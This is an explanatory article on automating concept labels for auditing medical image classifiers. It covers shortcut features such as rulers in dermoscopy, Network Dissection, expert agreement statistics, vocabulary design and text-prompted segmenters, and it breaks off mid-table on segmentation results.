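# Automated concept labels for auditing medical image classifiers

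## What a concept audit is and why its labels are costly

A diagnostic image classifier takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. In a concept audit, an auditor works out which visual concepts the classifier's internal units respond to (a calcification, an irregular border, a ruler lying on the skin) and then asks which of those concepts are signs of the disease. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of the disease. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) mentions chest tubes among the shortcuts that medical classifiers have learned.

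A hypothetical classifier detects melanoma in dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of the skin that also show structures just below the surface. At the hospital that supplied the training images, doctors tended to lay a ruler beside moles that already worried them, so a ruler appears in 60% of the melanoma photographs and 15% of the photographs of harmless moles. The classifier does well on the hospital's own test images, but its auditor suspects that it has learned to treat the ruler as a sign of melanoma.

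The invented classifier returns only a melanoma score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.8 looks the same whether the mole or the ruler produced it. Real classifiers have similar outputs. DermNet's *artificial intelligence* page explains that a skin-lesion classifier, at its simplest, has two classes, for example naevus (an ordinary mole) and melanoma. The network in *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* returns a value from 0 to 1, with higher values for invasive melanoma. MelAInoma, an eye-tumour system discussed in *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions*, returns a score from 0 to 100. Its developers set the decision threshold at 63, and users can move it to balance missed tumours against false alarms.

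### Activation maps and heatmaps

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has many filters that slide across the output of the layer below. In an audit, a "neuron" is one of these filters, which engineers also call a "unit" or "channel". Its response to an image is a grid of values called an activation map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer of the invented classifier has 512 neurons. In a photograph with a ruler along the left edge, neuron 212 gives high values along that edge.

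A heatmap combines all these activation maps into a single picture. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, gives each neuron's map a weight based on how strongly the score for a chosen diagnosis would change with that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values, which software lays over the image as colours. The combined picture doesn't show which neurons contributed to a bright patch or what pattern each of them responds to.

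A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classification, but not which feature of that part mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woodpecker image whose heatmap highlights the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The colour, the shape or both may have decided the classification, and the viewer has to guess which. A dermatologist has the same problem with a bright patch on the rim of a mole, which could reflect an irregular border, a colour or a hair that crosses there.

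Heatmaps may be unreliable even about where a network looks. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In one, a translucent watermark lay on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures; in another it lay on half of each; in the last there was none. The networks from the first setting did learn to use the watermark, since their area under the ROC curve (a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped being informative. Yet five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in test images for all the networks, including those trained without it. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave that area, and its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. The study did not test Grad-CAM, and it used pictures of cats and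 dogs rather than moles. Still, a ruler has sharp edges, so heatmaps would probably highlight it whether or not the network had learned to use it.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used Grad-CAM on a brain-tumour classifier for MRI slices. They added a training objective that drew the heatmaps towards the tumour, and the hottest pixel then fell inside the radiologists' outline in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Tests of what the classifier relied on gave mixed results. The new heatmaps did better when the researchers restored pixels in order of heat and measured how well the diagnosis recovered (0.78 against 0.73), but worse when they deleted pixels in the same order (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). A third test showed no difference. The study covers one dataset and one random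 seed, so the small differences are weak evidence. It still shows that a heatmap can move onto the lesion without clear evidence that the classifier relies on the lesion any more than before.

### Naming neurons with hand-drawn masks

An auditor finds out what a neuron responds to by comparing its activation maps with images whose contents are already known. A concept is a visual property that people can name, such as "pleural effusion" on a chest X-ray. The probing set is the images that the auditor runs through the classifier to record its neurons' activations, say 2,000 dermoscopy photographs. A mask is the set of pixels that belong to a concept in one image, such as those inside the outline a radiologist draws around a tumour on an MRI slice.

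Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned the comparison into a procedure. They merged several collections of everyday images into one probing set, Broden, which came with human annotations for 1,197 concepts. For each neuron *k* they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, M_k(x). Then they measured how well that region matched the mask L_c(x) of every concept *c*, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

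IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums run over the images *x* with annotations in the same category as *c*, such as objects or textures. The neuron's label is its best-matching concept, if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose over the whole probing set, neuron 212 of the invented classifier marks 300,000 pixels, the ruler masks contain 500,000, and 200,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 200,000 / 600,000, or 0.33. Studies of medical segmentation often report Dice instead, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In this example, Dice is 400,000 / 800,000, or 0.5. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, but Dice is higher for any partial overlap, so IoU and Dice scores cannot be compared directly.

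An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks, partly because the activation threshold keeps only a neuron's strongest responses, which seldom cover a whole object. In a later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a neuron that matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but its peak activation alone separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a separate set of images.

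The automatic names were moderately accurate. In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues asked online raters whether a name described most of the patches that activated a neuron. Among the neurons of the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The study also found that single neurons carry more nameable content than arbitrary combinations of them. Replacing the neurons of one layer with random mixtures, which loses no information, cut the number of distinct concepts by 80%. The method can only find concepts that someone has annotated, so if nobody has outlined rulers, neuron 212 will get some other name or none.

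### What the masks cost in medicine

Outlining a consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or debris) takes a radiologist, whereas almost anyone can outline a lamp. The first attempts to apply concept audits to medicine dealt with this expense in different ways.

In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had experts name neurons directly, without masks. Their mammogram classifier had 2,048 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They judged it infeasible to label them all, so they picked the 60 that most often influenced the classifier's decisions. They showed a radiologist and a medical physicist the image patches to which each of these neurons responded most strongly. At least one of the two experts recognised a medical phenomenon in 45 of the 60. The 1,988 neurons they had not picked stayed unnamed, and experts would have to repeat the work for a new classifier.

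*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applied Network Dissection to chest X-rays, a method now known as TSI. The annotations came from two public datasets, one with boxes around eight diseases and one with outlines of COVID-19 findings, parts of the lung and equipment. They covered only 14 concepts, compared with 1,197 in Broden. The method still distinguished two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. One had 65 neurons that matched a concept, and the other, whose training gave rare diseases more weight, had 100. But a box around a disease also includes healthy tissue. Khakzar and colleagues also summed the IoU only over images that contain the concept, so a "consolidation" neuron's score doesn't drop if it also responds to lungs without consolidation.

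Masks have an advantage over direct labelling. As Kim, Ahn and Kim (2024) point out in *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain*, the cost of expert labelling grows with the number of neurons, while one annotated set can be used for any number of classifiers. But the set is expensive to make. For the brain-tumour data that Akter and colleagues used, radiologists outlined tumours on 3,064 slices, which produced masks for only one concept. For the invented classifier, suppose a dermatologist needs two minutes to outline one sign in one photograph or to rule it out. Ten signs in 2,000 photographs would then take about 670 hours. Experts can also disagree about where an outline should go, and La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, list both inconsistency and cost as drawbacks of human annotation.

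Two kinds of model could automate the labeling. A text-prompted segmenter takes an image and a word or phrase and returns a mask. Given a dermoscopy photograph and the word "ruler", it marks the pixels it assigns to the ruler. An image–text model, of which CLIP is the best-known example, scores how well a phrase fits an image but doesn't return a mask. The phrase "chest X-ray with a feeding tube" should score higher on an X-ray with such a tube than on one without. La Rosa and Gilpin build their neuron explanations on masks from a text-prompted segmenter, while CLIP-Dissect names neurons from image–text scores alone. Automated masks are older than both methods. By 2020, Bau and colleagues had replaced hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model that covered 1,825 concepts, though only those in its training data.

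### Labels for images, regions and neurons

"Label" can mean three things in an audit, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. An image label records that something is present somewhere in a picture, such as "this photograph contains a ruler". A region label is a mask with a name attached, and it marks which pixels the thing occupies. A neuron label, such as "neuron 212: ruler", summarises how one part of the classifier behaves over the whole probing set.

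Image and region labels describe pictures, so a clinician can check them by looking, and their accuracy doesn't depend on which classifier the auditor is examining. A neuron label is a claim about the classifier, inferred from those labels and the recorded activations, and it can be wrong even if every mask is perfect. For example, neuron 212 might respond to any row of short dark lines, including hairs, but be named "ruler" because that was the closest term in the vocabulary. A high Dice score on rulers therefore means that the segmenter can find rulers, but it doesn't establish that the classifier has a ruler neuron.

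### What a neuron encodes and what the classifier uses

Even if neuron 212 is correctly labelled and responds only to rulers, the diagnosis may not depend on it, because the later layers may give its output almost no weight. Khakzar and colleagues warn that a strongly active neuron does not necessarily contribute to the prediction, so they ranked neurons by a separate measure of contribution. A label also does not show whether a neuron makes a diagnosis more or less likely. Wu and colleagues show a mammogram with a benign mass that their classifier called malignant. Experts had labelled the neuron that most influenced this result as detecting calcified blood vessels, a benign finding.

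The direct test is to switch the neuron off. Bau and colleagues did this in 2020 with a scene classifier, setting the output of chosen neurons to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Four of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, mattered most for recognising ski resorts. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important neurons, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Switching off those 20 barely changed accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene, which went from 53.3% to 52.6%, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the effect.

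A null result is harder to interpret. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that how selectively a neuron responds to one class is a poor guide to how much damage removing it does; in one set of networks the correlation was negative. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued in response that the damage has to be measured class by class, because a single neuron carries information about only a few classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cautions that if several neurons carry the same information, removing one may change little. To test the invented classifier, an auditor would therefore switch off the neurons labelled "ruler", one at a time and then all together, and compare the melanoma scores of photographs with and without a ruler.

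Editing an image can test whether a neuron's label is right or whether the classifier depends on a feature. *LINE* (2026) describes an experiment in which an image-generating model erased only the object that a neuron's label named. When the volcano or the steam train was erased, the activations of the corresponding neurons dropped almost to zero. This is good evidence that the labels were right, but it doesn't show whether those neurons affected any classification. An auditor who erases the ruler and measures the change in the melanoma score is testing whether the classifier as a whole depends on rulers, regardless of which neurons are involved. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, use the term "causal validity" to mean that changing the feature changes the prediction.

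The audit of the hypothetical classifier starts with a list of concepts, including the clinical signs of melanoma and suspected shortcuts such as the ruler. A segmenter or an image–text model labels the probing set, and the auditor checks a sample of those labels against expert annotations. The auditor then records the activations, names the neurons and estimates how many of those names labelling errors could have changed. Finally, the auditor switches neurons off and edits images to see which concepts the melanoma score depends on, and reports the findings to the clinicians who will decide whether to use the classifier.

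## Choosing the concepts and the expert annotations to compare with

An audit needs a list of concepts and a set of expert labels to check the automated labels against. Dermatology offers more of these than other specialties do. Dermatologists have published several image sets with expert labels, helped by the standard terms they use to describe skin.

### Expert-annotated image sets

Derm7pt is a dermoscopy set with labels for the seven-point checklist, a list of signs that doctors score when they suspect melanoma. Its images come from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. *Predicting the clinical management of skin lesions using deep learning* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2021) used 1,011 cases from the atlas. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) kept only the naevi and melanomas, which left 827 cases, 252 of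 them melanomas. PH2, an older dermoscopy set, has 200 images with seven attributes and an outline of each lesion. Both sets lack images of dark skin.

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) covers skin disease in general. Two dermatologists drew up 48 terms for shape, texture and colour. One dermatologist ticked the terms that applied to each of 3,230 images from online atlases and 656 from DDI, a set of images of biopsied lesions split about evenly between light, medium and dark skin tones. These are ordinary clinical photographs, so they can't serve as probing images for the invented dermoscopy classifier, although some of the terms also apply to dermoscopy. Some terms were also used far more often than others. In the atlas images, the dermatologist ticked "erythema" (redness) 2,139 times and "blue" five times.

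Masks of individual signs are scarcer. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) released 2,594 dermoscopy images with 12,970 masks for a public competition in 2018, described in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*. Each image has five masks, one for each of five attributes, and many of the masks must be empty because many moles lack some of the attributes. Codella and colleagues do not say who drew them. In the 2017 competition, described in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection* (2017), experts marked four structures: pigment network (a grid of brown lines), negative network (pale lines around darker patches), streaks (dark lines at the edge of a mole) and milia-like cysts (small white or yellow dots). The experts ticked superpixels, small patches that software forms from similar neighbouring pixels, instead of drawing outlines. This makes the annotations less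 variable, but a mask can be no finer than the superpixels.

*DermaVQA-DAS* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,864 masks for 2,945 photographs that patients took themselves. Nearly every photograph has masks from three medical annotators, which is rare, but the masks outline only the affected skin, not individual signs.

| Image set | Images | Concepts | Form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
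| Derm7pt | 1,011 cases | 7 | presence |
| PH2 | 200 | 7 | presence, plus lesion outline |
| SkinCon | 3,886 | 48 | presence |
| ISIC 2018 attributes | 2,594 | 5 | masks |
| DermaVQA-DAS | 2,945 | 1 (affected skin) | three masks per image |
| VinDr-Mammo | 20,000 | suspicion and density grades, findings | grades, plus location of findings |

VinDr-Mammo, in the last row, is a mammography set whose labels follow BI-RADS, the standard system in which radiologists report masses, calcifications, breast density and the suspicion of cancer. The two public chest X-ray sets that Khakzar and colleagues used have 14 concepts between them, some marked only with boxes. There are also sets of retinal photographs with concept labels. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) tested a model on one such set in *ViConEx-Med*, but note that medical image sets rarely mark concepts pixel by pixel. To get round this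 shortage, they made more than 10,000 synthetic skin images with masks for six colours.

Some larger datasets look like expert references but are already partly automated. MILK10k, described in Practical Dermatology's *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions* (2025), has 10,480 images from 5,240 lesions, most of them diagnosed by biopsy. But its concept scores come from an image–text model, as Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*. Checking automated labels against those scores would only compare one model with another.

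Wermelinger and colleagues merged four datasets into SkinLex, which has 20,411 records and uses SkinCon's 48 terms. For 11,364 of the records, a language model extracted the terms from captions or dialogues that accompanied the images. People who write captions seldom list the signs that are missing, so the extraction can label a sign as absent when nobody mentioned it. An auditor could use SkinLex to see which concepts occur together, but should be wary of its negative labels.

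### How far experts agree with one another

Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, had five dermatologists look for the same features in 200 dermoscopy images, about half of them melanomas. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the observers say yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most features scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The highest value was 0.55, for shiny white streaks, and the lowest was 0.05, for structureless brown areas. Kappa also varied with the wording of the question. It was 0.49 for whether a mole's structure was asymmetrical at all, but 0.36 for whether it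 was asymmetrical about zero, one or two axes.

*Expert Agreement* paints a much brighter picture. In *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, 20 experts annotated 248 images, with five readers for each image, and agreement was good to excellent for 14 of 31 features. Five features appear in the published figures of both studies:

| Feature | Fleiss' kappa (Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues) | Gwet's AC (*Expert Agreement*) |
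|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Negative network | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Irregular globules (uneven dark clumps) | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Blue-white veil (a hazy blue-white film) | 0.35 | 0.76 |

Part of the gap may be real, because the 20 readers were all experts and the images were chosen as good examples, whereas two of the five Spanish dermatologists had less than five years' experience with dermoscopy. But the two statistics also estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose two readers each find a sign in 5 of 100 images, and 2 of those images are the same. They agree on 94 images, the 2 where both see the sign and the 92 where neither does. Kappa is 0.37 because its estimate of chance agreement is 0.905, while Gwet's AC is 0.93 because its estimate is 0.095. A model's kappa is therefore not comparable with an expert AC.

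A third study, *Interobserver Agreement on Dermoscopic Features*, used kappa and still found better agreement on a similar sign. Seven dermatologists reviewed 182 melanomas, and their kappa for atypical blue-white structures was 0.62. The images included no benign moles, so this figure may not apply in an ordinary clinic.

Plain percentage agreement is the least informative of these measures when signs are rare. In SkinCon, independent dermatologists agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. But by the published counts, an atlas image has about three of its 48 boxes ticked, so someone who ticked nothing would match roughly 93% of the boxes. Daneshjou and colleagues don't say whether their 94% includes the empty boxes. If it does, it is nearly useless as a measure of expert agreement. In a separate check, a dermatologist accepted 97.6% of the existing ticks, but could see them while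 judging and was asked only to confirm them, not to look for missed signs.

Yim and colleagues reported the same problem. Agreement among their three annotators on 21 cases was 0.93 when measured by accuracy, but most of the answers were blank. When measured by F1 score, which gives no credit for matching blanks, agreement was 0.51.

For masks, Codella and colleagues report IoU, which they call the "Jaccard index". Three experts outlined whole lesions in 100 images, and their average pairwise IoUs were 0.743, 0.754 and 0.861. On the fine structures, the best competition entry reached an average IoU of only 0.473. Codella and colleagues suspect that poor agreement among experts is one reason for the low score, but there is no figure for expert agreement on these structures.

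Disagreement between experts limits what an auditor can learn by checking a segmenter against them. Suppose two dermatologists outline streaks in the same photographs and their masks have an IoU of 0.5. A segmenter that copied one dermatologist perfectly would score 0.5 against the other. So a segmenter that scores 0.5 could be as good as a dermatologist, and an auditor couldn't tell from the score alone.

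A model can agree with expert outlines more closely than experts agree with each other. The top competition entries reached an average IoU of about 0.84 for whole lesions, above the experts' average of 0.786, although the two averages come from different images. Even these entries fell below an IoU of 0.65 on 8 to 9% of the competition images. A model trained on thousands of outlines can learn the habits of the people who drew them, and it may then match their masks better than a colleague would, even if its outlines are no more correct than the colleague's.

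The choice of reference also affects the measured agreement. Yim and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.51 when they compared a segmenter's masks with whichever of the three human masks fitted best, and 0.42 when they averaged over all three. At least two experts should label the same sample, and the audit should report their agreement with each other next to the model's agreement with each of them, separately for every concept. If the experts barely agree on a concept, as with structureless brown areas, it should come off the list, because nobody could tell a good automated label from a bad one.

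### Ways to build a vocabulary

The most direct way to choose concepts is to ask clinicians. For SkinCon, two dermatologists proposed terms with the help of a textbook, and both had to approve every term before anyone looked at the images. Yim and colleagues had two dermatologists write 72 multiple-choice questions about skin problems, and two college graduates then checked that lay readers could follow them. Such terms are familiar to the people who will read the audit, but clinicians list the signs they look for themselves. All 48 SkinCon terms describe skin, so none could label a ruler in an image.

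Another source of concepts is the nouns and short phrases in radiology reports. Reports are plentiful and contain the words radiologists use, including those for tubes and implants. But "stable nodule" describes a comparison between two examinations, and "no effusion" mentions something that isn't in the image. Software that only collects the nouns would keep both. Radiologists also leave out whatever they find unremarkable, such as the letter that marks the left side of the film.

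Medical ontologies are more systematic. The best known is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a collection from the US National Library of Medicine that links terms from many medical vocabularies, so that "mole" and "melanocytic naevus" can lead to the same entry. Synonyms are a nuisance, and Wermelinger and colleagues found more than 6,000 different names for conditions in the four sets they merged. But most of what an ontology covers, such as drugs, laboratory tests and procedures, can't be seen in an image. UMLS is probably more useful for removing duplicates from a list of concepts than for writing one.

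A language model can list candidate concepts in seconds, and *A two-step concept-based approach* cites several projects that used one to spare experts the work. Asked for the X-ray signs of a collapsed lung, a model might reasonably offer "volume loss" and "crowded vessels". But a prompt that asks for signs of a disease will return signs of a disease, so the list will leave out rulers, which clinicians also overlook, and it may include signs that the images don't show. In *ViConEx-Med*, Patrício and colleagues chose the concepts themselves (six colours such as light brown and blue-grey) and had ChatGPT write only a clinical description of each. This suits an audit better, since people still decide what is on the list.

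The fact that a term adds nothing to the diagnosis is a poor reason to drop it from an audit. A classifier may have a neuron for scale even if plaque and redness would have been enough for the diagnosis, and without the term "scale" the auditor would misname it. Wermelinger and colleagues trained a model to sort skin conditions into nine groups from the concept labels alone. They could remove 8 of the 48 concepts without a significant loss on one accuracy measure, and 18 on another. But the variety of terms mattered, as the area under the ROC curve was 0.83 with all concepts, 0.71 with shapes only and 0.69 with colours only.

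### The mammography vocabulary

Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, combined several of these sources. They worked with two radiologists to build a vocabulary of 763 terms, 369 of them about mammography. These came from BI-RADS, the findings recorded in VinDr-Mammo, template-based reports that software generated for the same images, and the radiologists themselves. The 22 subcategories follow the order in which a radiologist works, from breast anatomy and locations through findings to interpretations and follow-up. Calcifications have 79 terms, masses 73 and density 38.

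The other 394 terms are ordinary words. Salahuddin and colleagues started from the 20,000 most frequent words in English, removed the 100 most common, and kept words for materials, natural things, objects and colours.

The list includes ordinary words because most automatic naming methods give a neuron the best-matching term, however bad the match. If every term were clinical, every neuron would receive a clinical name, and even an untrained network would appear to have learned clinical concepts. With ordinary words on the list, a neuron unrelated to breast disease can get a name that shows it is unrelated. The split also provides a baseline, since a method that picked terms at random would choose a mammography term 48% of the time. A share near one half is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything about mammograms.

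The clinical half has flaws, which Salahuddin and colleagues acknowledge. It contains both "density" and "densities", so two neurons that do the same thing can count as two concepts. "Stable calcification" can't be identified without an earlier mammogram. "Saline" and "peri-implant fluid" belong to ultrasound or MRI. Of the 54 distinct mammography terms that matched no neuron, 24 came from those other kinds of scan, so the raw count of missed concepts makes the network look worse than it is. An auditor can avoid much of this by including only terms that a clinician could point to in a single image of the kind the classifier receives.

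### Listing the possible shortcuts

A shortcut that is missing from the vocabulary can be mislabelled as a clinical sign. Without an entry for "ruler", neuron 212 might get the label "streaks". Streaks are a sign of melanoma, so the classifier's reliance on rulers would appear in the audit as reliance on a valid clinical feature.

A concept list made of common nouns can miss features that affect a classifier's predictions. It may include "ruler", but it is unlikely to include "surgical ink" or "chest drain". Daneshjou and colleagues cite a finding that X-rays of a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) were more likely to be misread as healthy if they showed no chest drain, the tube that treats the condition.

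The auditor therefore has to collect these terms deliberately. One simple method is to look through a few hundred training images and list everything that isn't part of the patient. For dermoscopy, the list would include rulers, ink, gel bubbles and the dark corners left by the lens. For chest X-rays, it would include tubes, drains, wires, pacemakers and text markers. For mammograms, it would include implants, surgical clips and the printed label for the view. The staff who took the pictures may know of others, such as a colour chart that only one clinic uses.

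For these terms the shortage of expert labels hardly matters, since the auditor can make the reference masks without a dermatologist.

### Choosing the probing images

The probing images should be the kind the classifier will process in use, and preferably ones it was not trained on. Daneshjou and colleagues tested only on DDI because the atlas images overlapped with the training data of the classifier they were examining. It also helps to include unused photographs from the hospital that supplied the training data. If an auditor used only a public set without rulers, neuron 212 would not activate and the auditor would never notice it.

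Each concept must also appear in enough images. SkinCon has no DDI image labelled "pustule" or "wheal", for instance, so an auditor who probed with DDI alone could not match any neuron to those terms. To find out how many images are enough, Daneshjou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from a skin model's internal activity. Accuracy levelled off at about 50 images, and only 22 of the 48 concepts had that many in the atlas images. This number is only a rough guide for naming neurons, which is a different task.

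Network Dissection can leave a neuron unlabeled even if it detects a rare sign perfectly. Suppose a sign appears in 1% of the invented probing set (20 of 2,000 photographs) and covers 2% of the area in each. It then covers 0.02% of all pixels. The method always keeps the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, a region 25 times as large. Even if that region contained every pixel of the sign, the IoU could not exceed 0.02 / 0.5, or 0.04, and a neuron needs more than 0.04 to get a label. If the auditor added photographs until the sign appeared in 10% of them, the highest possible IoU would rise to 0.4.

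But adding photographs can create new errors. If the auditor adds 100 melanomas with a blue-white veil from the invented hospital, about 60 will also have a ruler, and a method that uses only image-level labels may mislabel neuron 212 as "blue-white veil". Masks reduce this risk because the ruler and the veil cover different pixels. With either masks or image-level labels, it helps to balance the selection so that half of the photographs with a veil have a ruler, and half of those without a veil do too. Salahuddin and colleagues balanced a single concept when they probed a network with 42 mammograms with implants and 42 without.

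Combining datasets carries a similar risk. In SkinLex, one of the four sources supplies 96.7% of the records labelled "blue", and that source mixes clinical photographs with dermoscopy and microscope images. A neuron that responds to the general look of that source's images could easily be mistaken for a detector of blue.

### Five types of concept and a vocabulary for the example

Some concepts are harder than others for both people and models to mark in an image. The table sorts concepts into five types and gives a vocabulary for the invented classifier.

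| Type | What it covers | Terms for the invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | normal parts of the body | surrounding skin, hair, follicle opening, skin crease |
| Lesion | a growth or damaged area with its own outline | mole, ulcer |
| Fine sign | a small or faint structure within a lesion | pigment network, negative network, streaks, irregular globules, milia-like cysts, shiny white streaks, blue-white veil |
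| Descriptive attribute | a property of a lesion or region | asymmetrical structure, irregular border, three or more colours |
| Artefact | foreign objects, writing and traces of the imaging process | ruler, ink mark, text label, gel bubble, dark corner |

On a chest X-ray, the heart would count as anatomy, a consolidation as a lesion, and a feeding tube as an artefact. The list excludes diagnoses because an auditor would learn nothing about what a neuron responds to from the name "melanoma".

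The table has 21 terms, and the auditor adds 20 ordinary words such as "fence", "coin" and "leaf". If one of these ordinary words is the best match for a neuron, the auditor should still look at the images before dismissing it, because a neuron that detects pigment network might well match "fence" best.

Only the fine signs and descriptive attributes, ten concepts in all, need a dermatologist. At the two minutes per sign per photograph assumed earlier, labelling them in 100 photographs would take each dermatologist about 33 hours, so two dermatologists could both finish within a working week. Descriptive attributes will be the hardest to label, because it is unclear which pixels make a mole asymmetrical. The only obvious mask is the whole mole, which in any single photograph is the same as the mask for "mole".

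## Which clinical concepts segmenters can find from a word

The auditor of the invented classifier has 41 terms and 2,000 photographs, or 82,000 term-photograph pairs. *OPTED* (Gebremedhin, Hailu and Gebregziabher, 2026) reports that a text-prompted segmenter took about 1.3 seconds per photograph on a small graphics card. At 1.3 seconds per pair, the whole job would take about 30 hours, compared with the dermatologist's estimated 670 hours for only ten terms. But the masks are useful only if they are in the right place, and their accuracy varies greatly between concepts.

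### How a segmenter turns a phrase into a mask

SAM 3 is the third generation of Meta's Segment Anything Model. Earlier generations required the user to click on each object or draw a box around it. SAM 3 also accepts a noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (Xu, Udupa and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts as a text encoder, an image encoder, a module that fuses their outputs, a detector and a pixel decoder.

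Suppose the auditor enters a photograph and the word "ruler". The text encoder converts the word into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings. The image encoder divides the photograph into small patches and computes a vector for each. The fusion module adjusts the patch vectors according to the word, so the same photograph has different patch vectors for "ruler" and "hair".

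The detector has a fixed number of learned "queries". Each query picks out one candidate object, with a rough position and a score for how well the object fits the word. A separate "presence token" gives a score for how likely the whole photograph is to contain a ruler. SAM 3 multiplies the two scores. If a row of hairs fits "ruler" with a score of 0.7 but the presence score is 0.2, the candidate ends up with 0.14, and a user who discards everything below 0.3 gets no mask. If a candidate passes, the segmenter compares its vector with the pixel decoder's vector for each pixel, and the pixels that match well enough become the mask.

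Gebremedhin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 to flag doubtful photographs and kept only the highest-scoring mask in each. One mask is enough for an eyelid, but a mole can have twenty irregular globules, so an auditor should keep every mask above the threshold and merge them.

### Segmenters trained on medical images

SAM 3 learned from everyday pictures, and several groups have since trained segmenters on medical ones. *VoxTell* (Rokuss, Langenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two predecessors. BiomedParse learned from millions of two-dimensional images with masks and phrases, but these covered only 64 categories. SAT learned 497 classes from about 22,000 three-dimensional scans. VoxTell learned 1,087 concepts from more than 62,000 CT, MRI and PET scans (PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer).

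Two other models with similar names also start from SAM 3. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) built *MedSAM3* by retraining only the detector, on four sets of images, and leaving both encoders unchanged. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built *Medical SAM3* by retraining the whole model on 33 datasets with about 77,000 images.

SAT and VoxTell accept only three-dimensional scans, so they cannot label dermoscopy photographs or chest X-rays. Their results are still useful because they cover far more concepts than the tests on photographs do.

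The models also differ in how they combine words and images. BiomedParse and SAT combine them once, near the end of the computation, while VoxTell does so at five successive stages. When Rokuss and colleagues compared the two designs with the same training data and text encoder, the mean Dice was 0.55 with one stage and 0.62 with five. Increasing the training batch from 2 scans to 128 had a similar effect, raising Dice from 0.63 to 0.69.

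According to Rokuss and colleagues, the older models use text only to select from a fixed set of masks. If they are right, a word outside that set returns nothing or something arbitrary, so an auditor can't assume that a segmenter will work for a term just because it is ordinary medical English.

### Results with and without a box

Many published accuracy figures come from tests in which the segmenter was prompted with a box as well as a word. The testers computed the smallest box around the correct mask. Jiang and colleagues point out that this removes most of the difficulty of locating the target and leaves only its boundary to find.

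Liu and colleagues report results both ways, for SAM 3 as Meta released it and for MedSAM3. The figures are Dice scores.

| Target | SAM 3, word only | SAM 3, word and box | MedSAM3, word only | MedSAM3, word and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour (ultrasound) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Optic cup (retinal photograph) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Skin lesion (dermoscopy) | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
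| Polyp (endoscopy) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

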